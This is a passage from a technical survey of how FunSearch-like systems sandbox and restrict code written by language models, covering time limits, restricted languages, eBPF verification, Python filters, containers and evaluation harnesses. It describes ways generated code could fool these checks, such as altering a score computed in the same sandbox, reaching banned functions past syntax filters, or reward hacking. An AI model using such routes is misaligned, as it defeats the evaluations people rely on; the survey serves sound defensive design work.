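The example assumes that the skeleton provides the same number of empty bins for both sequences, but the skeleton that Chen and colleagues print creates one bin for every item in the full sequence. When the second 4 arrives, the function therefore receives a list of two entries for the short sequence (6 and 10) and four for the long one (6, 10, 10 and 10). A memoryless rule could pack both sequences optimally by opening a new bin for an item of size 4 whenever the list has more than two entries, and following best fit otherwise.

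The length of the list gives the number of items but not their sizes. The sequence 4, 4, 1, 1 also produces four entries, but here the 4s should go together because all four items fit in one bin.

Knowing the length of the sequence is useful in larger problems too. Herrmann and Pallez compared FunSearch's best rule for the OR-Library problems with best fit on 1,000 random sequences. With 500 items, the evolved rule used about 2% fewer bins on average, but with fewer than 90 items it did worse than best fit. A rule that knew the length could switch between the two.

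The best rule that Chen and colleagues evolved for sequences of 1,000 items changes its formulas depending on whether it receives more than 700 bins, between 351 and 700, or fewer. Suppose an item of size 50 could go into a bin with 52 units free or an empty bin with 150. With more than 700 bins, the rule scores the fuller bin at 1 and the empty bin at about 29, so it chooses the empty one. With between 351 and 700, the scores are about 80,000 and 28, so it chooses the fuller one. The number of bins with room starts at 1,000 and falls as bins fill up, which makes it a rough measure of how much of the sequence has passed.

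Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded packing rules that explicitly use the number of bins because they trained on sequences of 5,000 items, tested on sequences of 10,000, and needed rules that worked at different lengths. The exclusion was not meant to contain generated code, and rules could still use indirect clues to that number, such as the total free space in the list. Chen and colleagues instead ran their search directly on the OR-Library test sequences, where a rule tuned to one length could do well.

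### The controls FunSearch added

FunSearch runs each generated program in a sandbox. According to the supplement, the sandbox is meant to prevent unwanted actions, such as connecting to the internet or using too much memory, and to stop programs that take too long or never finish. The default time limit is 30 seconds. Without a limit, each endless loop would occupy an evaluator permanently, and 150 of them would halt a search with 150 evaluators.

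Other systems use similar limits. Chen and colleagues allowed 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the problem. *Sandboxed Evaluation*, part of GNU's manual for the programming language Guile, also begins with limits on time and memory. It says the safest way to run untrusted code is to use a new computer and then throw it away.

A function can survive the time limit even if it doesn't halt on every input. In the supplement's pseudocode, the limit applies to each test input separately, and a function needs to pass only one test to be stored. A cap set function that finishes in six dimensions but loops forever in eight could therefore be stored with a score for six dimensions alone.

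FunSearch's sandbox also leaves the skeleton exposed to the function. The evaluator runs the whole program, including the skeleton, in the sandbox and uses the number it returns as the score. This protects the computer and the network from the program, but it doesn't protect the score from the function, because the score is computed in the same sandbox where the function runs.

FunSearch also rejects programs that call earlier versions of the evolved function. The prompt shows the model two earlier versions, so without this rule a new version could be a single line that calls one of them. The rule forces each version to contain its own scoring code, but it doesn't restrict what that code does.

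Fawzi and the other FunSearch researchers released their code without the sandbox, the language model or the system for running many evaluators at once. They expected users to supply their own, so anyone who runs the search has to decide how to isolate the generated code. A modified copy by the GitHub user jonppe adds two options. The stronger one runs the code in a container, which gives it a separate view of the file system. The weaker one only uses a separate process, which jonppe describes as not fully safe but useful for keeping invalid code from breaking the search.

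### Why no check can settle every case

Another approach would be to inspect each function before running it and reject any that could loop forever or cause side effects. No program can do this correctly for all possible functions, because none can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually finish. That task is called the *halting problem* and goes back to work by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936.

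No checker can correctly determine, for every function, whether it finishes from its text alone. If such a checker existed, someone could write a priority function that runs it on the function's own text. The function would then loop forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and return 0 if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

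*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack, such as returning 0 for every vector. For any program *P*, one can write a priority function that first runs *P* and then returns 0. This function returns 0 for every vector if *P* finishes, and returns nothing if *P* runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether a function returns 0 for every vector would therefore solve the halting problem for *P*.

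The same construction works for side effects. If the function runs *P* and then writes a file, it writes the file only if *P* finishes. So no checker can determine, for every function, whether it will ever write a file.

These results rule out a single checker that is right about every function, but one can still prove that a particular function is safe. For example, the starting function for cap sets always finishes because it only returns 0. The results also concern programs with unlimited time and memory. Running a function for 30 seconds shows whether it finishes on a given input within that time, but doesn't show what happens on other inputs.

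A *conservative check* avoids the problem by accepting a function only if it can establish that the function has the required property. Such a check might allow arithmetic, comparisons and loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and reject recursion, open-ended loops and calls to anything outside a short list of safe operations. Every function it accepts will finish, though some may take a long time. But it will reject some harmless functions, such as one that uses an open-ended loop to count to ten.

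How much such a check limits the search depends on what good functions need. The priority functions in the supplement for symmetric admissible sets loop only over a vector's entries and do simple arithmetic, so they could pass. The function for the 754-point set would pass only if the list of safe operations included the itertools and NumPy functions it uses.

The checks in kitft's version of FunSearch allow only libraries on a permitted list, but they allow any function that isn't on a banned list. They can therefore reject harmless code, such as a function that uses Python's `repr` to turn a number into text, and still accept code that does something unwanted. According to the documentation, there are many ways around these checks, but they are sufficient for the project's purposes. A language that offers only safe operations doesn't need a list of banned functions, because code that uses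 any other operation doesn't run.

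## Languages and runtimes that restrict the function

Long before language models could write code, researchers used *genetic programming* to evolve scoring functions written only in arithmetic, whose operations are all safe. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, alters them at random, swaps parts between good ones and tests the results. The skeletons around these functions looked much like FunSearch's. Richer languages let a function do more, but most of the features they add bring back some risk that arithmetic excludes.

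### Arithmetic expression trees

Burke, Hyde and Kendall (2006), in *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming*, evolved rules for online bin packing. A fixed loop went through the open bins and ran a small evolved program on them to choose where to put each item. The program was an *expression tree*, a formula in which each operation takes its inputs from the operations or variables below it. *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming*, by Burke, Hyde and colleagues, gives the variables as the item's size *S*, the bin's capacity *C* and the total size *F* of the items already in the bin. The operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute value and ≤. The ≤ operation returned 1 for true and −1 for false so that other operations could use the result.

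Such a program always finishes, because the tree has a finite number of operations and each runs at most once per call. No operation can store a value for the next call, open a file or change the loop's variables, so no combination of them can either.

Dividing by zero would stop the program, so *protected division* returns a fixed number instead, and the choice of number can change the packing. For example, the formula *C* ÷ (*C* − *F* − *S*) divides the capacity by the space the item would leave. With a capacity of 10 and an item of size 3, bins with 6, 4 and 10 units free score about 3.3, 10 and 1.4, so the bin with 4 has the highest score, as in best fit. A bin with exactly 3 units free would be a perfect fit, but its score divides by zero. If protected division returns 1, a common choice, that bin scores lower than all the others. In later experiments, Burke and colleagues made it return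 a much larger number.

Burke and colleagues' language was far weaker than Python, but their loop guaranteed less than FunSearch's skeleton. FunSearch passes the function only bins with room for the item, while their loop also passed it bins without enough room. FunSearch's starting rule, which scores a bin by the negative of the space left after placing the item, becomes *S* + *F* − *C* in their notation. For an item of size 3 and a bin with 1 unit free, this gives +2, higher than any bin with room can score, so their loop would overfill that bin. The evaluator heavily penalized illegal packings, so such formulas were unlikely to survive, but overfilling remained possible.

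The loop also affects which rules a formula can express. In the 2006 experiments, the loop put each item into the first bin with a positive score, and the best evolved programs behaved like first fit. A later loop scored every bin and chose the one with the highest score, and the search found rules that outperformed best fit. Burke and colleagues write that the first loop cannot express best fit and that the second cannot express first fit. They are right about the first loop, because its formula receives one bin at a time. Best fit puts an item of size 3 into a bin with 6 units free if the only other bin has 10, but not if the other bin has 4, and the formula gets the same numbers for the bin with 6 units free in both cases. The second loop, as printed, can express first fit. The formula *S* ≤ *C* − *F* scores 1 for every bin with room and −1 for the rest, and the loop changes its choice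 only for a strictly higher score, so it keeps the first bin with room.

A formula that uses only *S*, *F* and *C* for one bin at a time cannot compare bins with each other, which excludes some useful rules, such as FunSearch's rule for Weibull-distributed items. Passing more variables to the formula can partly make up for this. Burke and colleagues suggest the number of items packed so far, the smallest and largest sizes seen, and the average size. With these, the rule can use information about earlier items without storing anything itself.

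### Programs with holes

A *program sketch* is a program that people write except for a few marked holes. A *grammar*, a set of rules for building expressions, determines what can go into each hole. For example, a packing rule could have this form:

```
if item > [number]:    score = [expression]
otherwise:             score = [expression]
```

If the grammar allows ten numbers and five expressions, the sketch covers 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 functions, few enough for a computer to test them all. If the expressions contain only arithmetic, the function can loop, store data or call a library only where a person wrote that step into the sketch. The disadvantage is that someone must know the general form of a good rule in advance.

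A grammar can also include loops if it limits how many times each one repeats. Burke and colleagues describe work by Keller and colleagues, who used a grammar to build methods for the traveling salesman problem. One building block repeats another method up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the route improves. If a grammar allowed one such block inside another, the inner method could run up to a million times, but the program would still finish.

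X-evolve, the variant of FunSearch that marks parts of its code as adjustable, also fills these holes from lists of options. The holes speed up the search but don't restrict what the function can do, because the language model writes both the options and the code around them.

### Languages in which every function finishes

A *total language* accepts only functions that finish, but doesn't fix their form in advance. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) proposes such a discipline for functional programming, in which programs consist of equations that define functions. The main rule is that a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input. For example, a function that sums the list (2,0,1) can take the first entry and call itself on (0,1), then (1), then the empty list, where it has to stop.

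A compiler can check this rule from the text alone, without a proof from the programmer. The check is therefore conservative and rejects some functions that always finish. For example, Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor goes from 12 and 8 to 8 and 4, then to 4 and 0, and stops. The compiler rejects it because each remainder, though smaller than the number it replaces, is not a part of that number in the sense the rule requires. A programmer can get the method accepted by adding a counter that starts high enough and goes down by one at each step.

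Turner's discipline treats endless data separately, as *codata*. A packer that handles an endless stream of items can't finish, so it must instead produce each placement after a finite amount of work.

Turner's rule also accepts a function that calls itself twice on the rest of a list, and such a function can take impractically long to run even on a short list. An evaluator for a total language therefore still needs a time limit.

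### Purity that a signature can show

In Python, a function's signature doesn't list everything the function reads. In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close present a subset of Java in which it can. A checker rejects code outside the subset. The subset has no mutable global variables, and its library calls can reach files or the network only if the caller passes in an object that permits it. If none of a function's arguments can change or give such permission, the function has nothing to modify and is pure, which a reader can see from the argument types without reading the body. Researchers tested how practical these rules are by adapting an encryption library and an experimental voting machine to them.

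A packing rule written as a pure function could not read the items still to come, because the skeleton doesn't pass them to it. It could still use the number of bins, which it can get from its arguments, as a clue to the length of the sequence. It could also loop forever, because a pure function isn't guaranteed to terminate.

Purity also rules out some harmless uses of memory. A cap set function that runs its own search would have to repeat the search for every vector. The skeleton can instead compute the result once and pass it in, but that moves work from the evolved function into the fixed program.

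### Starlark

Starlark looks like Python, which makes it closer to the code that language models already write for FunSearch. Google designed it for Bazel, a tool that builds software from source files. Bazel's *Starlark Language* lists recursion among the features Starlark does not allow. Starlark in Bazel also has no open-ended `while` loop, so a function can repeat steps only by looping over a collection. In Python, such a loop can still run forever if it adds an item to the collection on every round. In Starlark, changing a collection while looping over it is an error, so each loop has a fixed number of rounds.

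Starlark restricts stored state by *freezing* data. A file's code can change the lists and dictionaries it creates while Bazel is loading the file. Bazel then freezes them, and any later attempt to change them causes an error. Suppose an evolved function's file creates an empty list, and the function counts its calls by appending an entry to the list each time. If the skeleton calls the function only after loading the file, the first append fails. According to Bazel's documentation, these restrictions ensure that files loaded in parallel cannot interfere with each other and always give the same result.

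Freezing could also protect data that a skeleton shares with the function. If Chen and colleagues' traveling salesman skeleton passed the function a frozen route and the function tried to sort the cities in it, the attempt would cause an error and leave the route unchanged.

*What is Starlark?*, an introductory web page, describes the language as having no access to files, the network or the system, and as safe for untrusted code. The core language does lack this access, but Google's *Starlark in Go* notes that the application running Starlark may add its own functions. If the application adds one that reads files, every Starlark function it runs can read files. Starlark code can also run out of memory in a short, finite loop. Doubling a one-item list 40 times would produce about a trillion entries.

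The restrictions also exclude ordinary Python libraries. To run the function FunSearch used to build its 754-point set, someone would have to rewrite its library calls or provide equivalent functions in the host application.

### The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already runs untrusted functions inside a fixed program. Users can load small programs into it through a system called eBPF and attach them to *hooks*, points where the kernel calls them, such as the arrival of a network packet. A mistake in ordinary kernel code can crash the whole machine, so before accepting an eBPF program the kernel runs a *verifier*, which analyzes the program's instructions and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in kernels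 up to version 6.7.

The verifier first maps how the program can jump between instructions and rejects programs with endless loops or unreachable instructions. It then simulates every possible path, tracking the range of values each variable can have. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a program that tests whether a variable between 10 and 30 is greater than 20. The verifier continues with two cases, 10 to 20 and 21 to 30. If the program then used the variable as a position in a list with positions 0 to 20, the first case would be safe, but the verifier would reject the program because of the second.

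Before version 5.3, the Linux kernel accepted no loops, and its documentation page *eBPF verifier* still describes that rule. Newer versions accept a loop if the verifier can simulate its iterations and show that it ends. A loop with 100 iterations of 20 instructions counts as at least 2,000 instructions, and branches inside it add more. The verifier rejects a program when the count exceeds one million. A priority function that looped over the eight entries of a vector would stay far below this limit, but one that compared all 130,816 pairs in a 512-vector cap set, with ten instructions per pair, would exceed it unless the verifier recognized enough repeated states to skip part of the work.

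Memory access follows similar rules. A program that handles network packets receives the start and end positions of the packet's data. If the program checks that the packet has at least 14 bytes, the verifier lets it read those bytes on the path where the check succeeds. Reading a 15th byte requires another check. The verifier also rejects programs that read memory before writing to it, use memory after releasing it, or treat an arbitrary number as a memory address.

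Anything else an eBPF program does in the kernel goes through *helpers*, functions that kernel developers have approved for that type of program. A program that filters network traffic can call a different set of helpers from one that monitors the kernel. The verifier checks that each call has arguments of the right type, but it cannot make a dangerous helper safe, so the developers have to consider the consequences of each helper before approving it for a program type.

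Unlike pure functions, eBPF programs can keep state. They store it in *maps*, tables that persist between calls and can pass data to programs outside the kernel. The verifier checks that the program stays within the map's memory, but not whether the stored values make sense.

Once the verifier has accepted a program, the kernel runs it without time-consuming safety checks, usually as native machine code. This makes the program fast, but it also means a bug in the verifier can let an unsafe program into the kernel. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier removes unused code only from programs loaded by privileged users, partly because a bug in that step could create a security hole.

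An accepted program can still disrupt a server, as an introductory example from Gbadamosi and colleagues shows. The program examines each incoming packet and makes the kernel drop all traffic sent by UDP over IPv4, a common way of sending data without first setting up a connection. It finishes quickly, reads only memory it has checked and returns a permitted value. It would also block every video call to a server that receives calls this way.

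### PolicySmith

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues used eBPF to check functions written by a language model. Their system, PolicySmith, follows FunSearch's design. Its human-written template also includes instructions on what the missing function may do, such as which libraries it may import. The model's code can violate these instructions, so a separate checker tests each candidate.

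The first application was caching. A cache keeps a limited number of objects in fast storage and has to remove some to make room for others. The fixed code keeps the objects sorted by score and removes the one with the lowest. The evolved function updates an object's score whenever the object enters the cache or a program requests it. Its inputs include the object's size, its age, the number of requests for it, summary figures for the whole cache and a list of recently removed objects. The template thus gives the function a record of past events that the function doesn't have to keep itself.

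Each search produced 500 candidates in 20 rounds of 25, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. About 92% compiled at the first attempt. Here the checker was essentially the compiler, which catches malformed code but doesn't determine whether a loop ends. The model was also told to make caching code fast enough, for instance by never scanning the whole cache, but nothing enforced this unless someone added a check.

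Eight searches, each using a recording of requests from one machine, cost about $7 in total for the model. Every resulting function matched or beat all 14 established caching rules on the recording used to select it. Dwivedula and colleagues then tried the functions on other recordings from the same collections:

| Collection | Recordings | Share on which each of the four functions beat every established rule |
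|---|---|---|
| CloudPhysics | 105 | 48%, 42%, 31%, 14% |
| Microsoft Research Cambridge | 14 | 64%, 57%, 57%, 21% |

They conclude that the functions do not overfit to a single recording. The results for the best functions support this, since only one established rule had a better average than the top function in each collection. But the weakest function in each collection beat all the established rules on only a few recordings, so the conclusion doesn't hold equally for all eight functions. All of these tests ran in a simulator.

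The other application was congestion control, which sets the *congestion window*, the amount of data a computer can send before waiting for confirmation that earlier data has arrived. Linux requires a congestion-control method to provide five functions, and PolicySmith lets the model write only the one that sets the window. The fixed code supplies measurements such as the shortest round-trip time and the amount of data in transit, along with their recent history. The generated function runs as an eBPF program and writes the new window to a map.

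The verifier accepted 63 of 100 candidates at the first attempt. Another 19 passed after the model received the error messages, and the verifier rejected the remaining 18. The most common errors were decimal arithmetic, which the kernel doesn't allow in these programs, and division without first checking for zero. The ban on decimal arithmetic illustrates the drawback of a conservative check, since such arithmetic is harmless in an ordinary Python scoring function.

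The accepted functions used between 23% and 98% of the capacity of an emulated 12-megabit-per-second connection, and added an average queuing delay of between 2 and 40 milliseconds. Dwivedula and colleagues were testing whether a model could write acceptable kernel code and did not search for the best method, so their results are weak evidence of how well an evolved method could perform. The results do show that a function can run safely and still leave about three quarters of the connection's capacity unused.

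### Filters on ordinary Python

Most FunSearch-like systems keep Python and add protection around it. One such protection is a *syntax-tree filter*, which checks the structure of the code before it runs. Python can turn source text into a tree whose branches represent assignments, loops, imports and function calls, and the filter can reject any tree with an unwanted branch. This is more reliable than searching the text for words such as "open", which would also flag a harmless comment containing the word.

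kitft's version of FunSearch checks code in this way for imports and banned functions. Such filters are hard to make complete because Python offers many routes to the same function. An object gives access to its class, the class gives access to related classes, and some of those can lead to file operations without the banned name ever appearing in the code. A filter could block these routes too, but it would then reject more ordinary code.

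A filter can also change code instead of rejecting it. LLM4AD can replace every division in a function with a protected one. LLM4AD's *Evaluation and SecureEvaluator* shows that the replacement adds 0.00001 to the divisor, so dividing by zero gives a large number instead of an error. The addition also slightly changes every other division, and it creates a new division by zero when the original divisor is exactly −0.00001.

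### Processes, WebAssembly and containers

Running the function in a different process from the skeleton protects the skeleton's variables, because the operating system keeps the memory of separate processes apart. The skeleton sends a vector, and the function's process sends back a score. These messages should contain only plain numbers, because pickle, Python's standard format for exchanging objects, can run code when the receiver loads a message. That would let the function run code in the skeleton's process.

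If the skeleton starts a new process for every call, the function also loses anything it stored in memory. But if Python takes 20 milliseconds to start, the 6,561 calls for an eight-dimensional cap set require more than two minutes of startup time alone, while FunSearch's default limit for the whole program is 30 seconds. Starting one process per test is much faster and prevents the function from carrying information between tests, although it can still keep information from earlier calls within a test.

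A new process normally has the same permissions as the program that started it, so it can still write files and use the network. A function could store data on disk and read it on its next call. Preventing this requires additional limits on what the process can access.

WebAssembly, a low-level code format originally made for web browsers, provides such limits by default. Many programming languages can compile to it. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can call only the outside functions that the host program gives it, called imports. A priority function that does only arithmetic needs no imports, and without them it can't open a file or contact another computer, whatever its code contains. It can still loop forever or store data between calls. The host can deal with these problems by limiting the number of instructions and creating a new copy of the module for each call.

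Running Python code in WebAssembly usually means putting a whole Python interpreter in the module. The evolved function can't reach the skeleton if only the function runs in the module, but if the skeleton runs in the same interpreter, the function can change it as easily as it could without WebAssembly.

The same is true of containers, which can also limit memory, processor time and network access. Containers are the most convenient strong option because they can run existing Python code and libraries without changes. But they share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let code escape. They can also slow a search. In kitft's version, for example, the container option cannot run several evaluations at once.

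### What current tools provide

LLM4AD evaluates functions through a component called SecureEvaluator. According to the tutorial, it guards against endless loops, unexpected errors, excessive memory use and leftover processes, all of which would interrupt a search. The tutorial does not list reading files or using the network among these, and its example functions import a library.

In LLM4AD, the user writes the scoring code, which calls the generated function directly, so both run in the same interpreter. An optional setting compiles the function with Numba, which speeds up numerical Python code. Numba supports only part of Python, so it also rejects some code as a side effect.

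AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, can evolve larger parts of a program than a single function. Google Cloud offers it as a service, but users must build the evaluation program themselves. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages. *Validation* checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running its main logic. A program that fails gets a huge penalty and goes no further. *Verification* runs the remaining programs in an isolated environment and tests whether they behave correctly. *Evaluation* then measures performance.

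In Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, validation can include security reviews and checks on the outside services that the code uses. Verification should include penalties against reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the intended task. These are instructions for users, so how well they protect a search depends on how well its user follows them.

Google Cloud also recommends treating even strict requirements as gradual penalties, so that an almost correct program scores better than a completely wrong one. This helps the search, but unlike a skeleton that can only build valid results, it doesn't guarantee validity. Suppose a packing program's score is the negative of the number of bins it uses, minus 1 for each overfilled bin. A program that overfills one bin to use two fewer bins then scores higher than a valid program. The penalty has to outweigh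 anything a program could gain by breaking the requirement, and the final result still needs a strict check.

The recommended design also has the evaluator return error messages and logs with the score. It adds these messages and logs to later prompts so that the language model can learn from failures. If those logs include text printed by a generated program, that program can affect what the model writes next even if it fails every test.

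### Remaining risks by mechanism

The table shows what a generated function could still do under each mechanism, assuming the mechanism works as intended and is the only restriction. None of the mechanisms controls what happens when other software acts on the returned value.

| Mechanism | Run forever | Keep state between calls | Reach files or the network | Interfere with the skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
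| Arithmetic expression tree | no | no | no | no |
| Sketch with arithmetic holes | only through the human-written part | only through the human-written part | only through the human-written part | only through the human-written part |
| Total, pure functional language | no, but it can take very long | no | no | no |
| Pure function in Joe-E | yes | no | no | no |
| Starlark, after freezing | no, but it can take very long | no | only through functions the host adds | only by changing unfrozen arguments |
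| eBPF | no | yes, in maps | only through approved helpers | only through approved helpers and maps |
| Syntax-tree filter on Python | yes, unless it bans open-ended loops and recursion | usually | harder, but often possible | harder, but often possible |
| New process for every call | yes, without a time limit | only through files or other outside storage | yes | not through shared memory |
| WebAssembly, function only | yes, without an instruction limit | yes, unless each call gets a new copy | only through imports | only through imports |
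| Container around the whole program | yes, without a time limit | yes | only what the container permits | yes |
| LLM4AD's SecureEvaluator | no, a time limit stops it | yes, within an evaluation | yes | yes, including the scoring code |

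## Experiments that widen or narrow the part being evolved

Languages and runtimes limit what a function can do while it runs. Researchers have also varied how much of the program the model writes, usually to find which division of work produces the best results.

### FunSearch with a different interface

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of FunSearch on one target, a full-size admissible set called I(15,10). Each vector in the set has 15 entries, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and exactly ten of them are nonzero. An admissible set follows two rules. For any two of its vectors, in either order, some position has a 0 in the first and a nonzero entry in the second. For any three vectors, some position has either 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and one nonzero entry. The first rule means that no two vectors can have their nonzero entries in the same ten positions. There are 3,003 ways to choose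 ten positions out of 15, so a full-size set has 3,003 vectors.

Each version of the system had five runs:

| Version | Runs that found a full-size set |
|---|---|
| Full system with the code model Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population instead of several islands | 0 of 5 |
| Only the initial prompt, without evolution | 0 of 5 |
| "Without skeleton" | 0 of 5 |
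| StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The label "without skeleton" overstates the change, which affected only the evolved function's interface. The function returned a list of all candidate vectors in order of preference instead of a score for each vector. Fixed code still went down the list and added each vector that broke no rule, so every result was guaranteed to be valid.

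Both interfaces allow the same results, because scores can be used to sort vectors into a list, and positions in a list can be used as scores. The experiment therefore shows that good functions were harder to find when the model also had to write code that lists and orders every candidate. Such code can introduce new errors, such as leaving out vectors that the set needs. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the model writes the validity check too.

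Five runs per version are also too few to draw strong conclusions from the success counts. If two successes fell at random among ten runs, both would land in the full system's five about 22% of the time. The full system also did better on a second measure, the average size of the largest set found. The researchers describe the skeleton and the evolution of prompts as particularly critical.

### Random mutations instead of a language model

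Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed list of operations for the random-mutation version. The list contained six operations on two values, such as addition and modulo, along with array indexing and 14 NumPy functions, such as the logarithm and the median. Each mutation inserted a new variable holding the result of a randomly chosen operation, and could also delete or alter existing operations. Every run stayed at least 240 vectors short of the full size, even after more than 50 million programs.

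The researchers concluded that the language model is critical, but their comparison changed both how the system proposes new programs and what language it can write them in. The list of operations available to the mutations has no comparisons, branches or loops, and the published FunSearch function for I(15,10) uses all three. It loops over the 15 positions, compares each entry with earlier ones, and adds or subtracts points depending on the result. The researchers tried to make their best programs reachable by mutation, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand. The runs may have stalled because the mutations were random, because the list was too limited, or both. Separating these causes would require testing a language model restricted to the same list, or random mutations with access to all of Python.

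Other experiments changed only the proposer. When Codey and StarCoder wrote Python for the same skeleton, only Codey found full-size sets, although StarCoder's were large enough to beat the previous record for the cap set capacity. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, trained three small language models during the search, using the scores of the programs each model had written. They compared each trained model with an untrained copy in a search like FunSearch, with ten runs per version and up to 22,400 programs per run. The tasks were bin packing, the traveling salesman problem and a puzzle about fitting blocks onto a grid. In every case, the best 50 programs scored higher on average with training. So the proposer matters even when the interface and the language stay the same, but no experiment here shows how much the language contributes.

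### Searching only symmetric sets

FunSearch didn't find a full-size I(15,10) with its general skeleton for admissible sets. All the I(15,10) runs in the table used a tighter skeleton that builds only symmetric sets. It divides the 15 positions into five groups of three, and whenever the set contains a vector, it must also contain every vector made by rotating the entries within a group. For example, if one group is 0,0,1, the set also contains the versions with 0,1,0 and 1,0,0.

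The skeleton describes each group by one of seven patterns: 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 and 222. Every other triple is either a rotation of one of these or impossible in a symmetric admissible set. For example, 112 and its rotations contain no zeros, so together they would break the first rule.

| | General skeleton | Symmetric skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 3<sup>15</sup> = 14,348,907 | 7<sup>5</sup> = 16,807 |
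| Combinations with ten nonzero entries | 3,075,072 | 2,432 |
| Combinations in a full-size set | 3,003 | 101 |

Both skeletons use the function to score only the combinations with ten nonzero entries, and the symmetric skeleton has about a thousandth as many of these to score. Each combination it accepts can also add as many as 243 vectors at once, because each of the five groups can have three rotations.

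Extra restrictions helped a conventional constraint solver too. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of one in parallel for at least 50 hours each, with and without constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand:

| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | found | no | no | no | no |
| Solver with Tyrrell's constraints | found | found | found | no | no |
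| FunSearch, general skeleton | found | found | found | found | no |
| FunSearch, symmetric skeleton | found | found | found | found | found |

The table has no row for a solver restricted to symmetric sets, so it doesn't show how much of FunSearch's success on I(15,10) came from searching for programs and how much came from the symmetry. The I(15,10) set helped raise the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2184, which came from I(12,7), to 2.2194, an intermediate step toward 2.2202.

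The tighter skeleton can produce only symmetric admissible sets, and fewer than 1% of full-size I(12,7) sets are symmetric, according to the supplement. The restriction would have done no harm here, because three of five runs with the general skeleton found a full-size I(12,7) set, and all three sets were symmetric. On a problem whose best solutions are not symmetric, the same restriction could exclude all of them.

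This kind of narrowing doesn't restrict what the generated code can do. The skeleton turns each combination back into a 15-entry vector before calling the function, so the function takes the same arguments as before and returns the same kind of number. A function that wrote a line to a file on every call could still do so, but it would write 2,432 lines instead of about three million.

### Showing the function the partly built set

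A skeleton can also pass the function more information. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried to let the cap set function use the partly built set, but they were unsuccessful and give no figures. Computing time may have been one obstacle. In eight dimensions, the skeleton normally calls the function 6,561 times, once per vector. If it rescored every vector after each addition, building a set of 512 could take up to 3.4 million calls.

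Zhai and colleagues let the priority function in X-evolve take the partial solution as an argument, but they sometimes omit that argument to save time. Including it is worthwhile only if it improves the function's choices enough to make up for testing fewer programs.

### X-evolve: more programs from each model call

In X-evolve, the model marks parts of its code as adjustable and lists several options for each. Three parts with three options each give 27 programs. One function for a large admissible set had 3<sup>31</sup> versions, about 600 trillion, which was too many to test.

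The search instead proceeds in rounds:

1. It picks options at random to make a first batch of programs, and runs them.
2. It gives each option the highest score of any program that contained it.
3. It makes another batch, choosing high-scoring options more often. An untested option starts with the best score of any option for the same part, so that the search will try it.
4. It stops when several rounds bring no improvement, and discards options that don't appear in the best programs.

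The reduced program then becomes an example in later prompts.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of the adjustable parts on a graph problem like the one behind FunSearch's 754-point set. The search passed 9,126 points in fewer than 11 model calls with adjustable parts, but needed more than 2,854 without them. The total number of programs run fell only slightly, and a large batch size could lead to more than a million test runs.

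Zhai and colleagues estimated the cost of 20,000 model calls at about $18. Within that budget, three of five X-evolve runs found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, compared with four of FunSearch's 140 runs. X-evolve also used newer models, a different rule for restarting weak searches and a hint about symmetry in the prompt, so the comparison isn't controlled. The restarts seem to have mattered, since none of five runs without them reached 512.

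The hint is that the score depends on relationships between certain entries, such as those at opposite ends of the vector. It narrows the search, though the model is free to ignore it. In tests with 10,000 calls each, the hint helped the search for symmetric admissible sets but hurt the search on the graph problem, so even an optional restriction that suits one problem can hurt the search on another. Starting from a good function for a smaller case helped on both problems.

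### AlphaEvolve and larger parts of a program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare their system with FunSearch on several points:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Part evolved | one function | an entire file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to test a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerator chips |
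| Programs sampled | millions | thousands |
| Information in the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, context and feedback |

The line counts are approximate, since FunSearch's published function for I(15,10) is about 30 lines long. AlphaEvolve's wider scope is optional, because users mark the blocks of code it may change and the rest of the file acts as a skeleton. For scheduling jobs in Google's data centers, it evolved only one scoring function.

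The comparison can't show what the wider scope contributed, because so many other things changed between the two systems. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and would like a deeper explanation of it. He also notes that AlphaEvolve's developers hadn't said how much time and tuning their results took, or on which problems the system found no improvement.

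An experiment within AlphaEvolve better isolates the effect of how much of the program can evolve. The task was to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The initial program searches for such a method numerically, using code that chooses starting values, a *loss function* that measures how far an attempt is from a correct method, and an optimizer that adjusts the attempt to reduce the loss. In the restricted version, AlphaEvolve could change only the loss function. Over three runs, Novikov and colleagues found that the full version, without this restriction, did significantly better.

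One example suggests why the restricted version performed worse. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered the starting values, the optimizer, the loss function and the ranges of settings to try. A search restricted to the loss function could not have rewritten the optimizer or the starting values. But the experiment tested only one choice of function. If the model had written the step that updates each attempt instead, the restricted version might have performed better.

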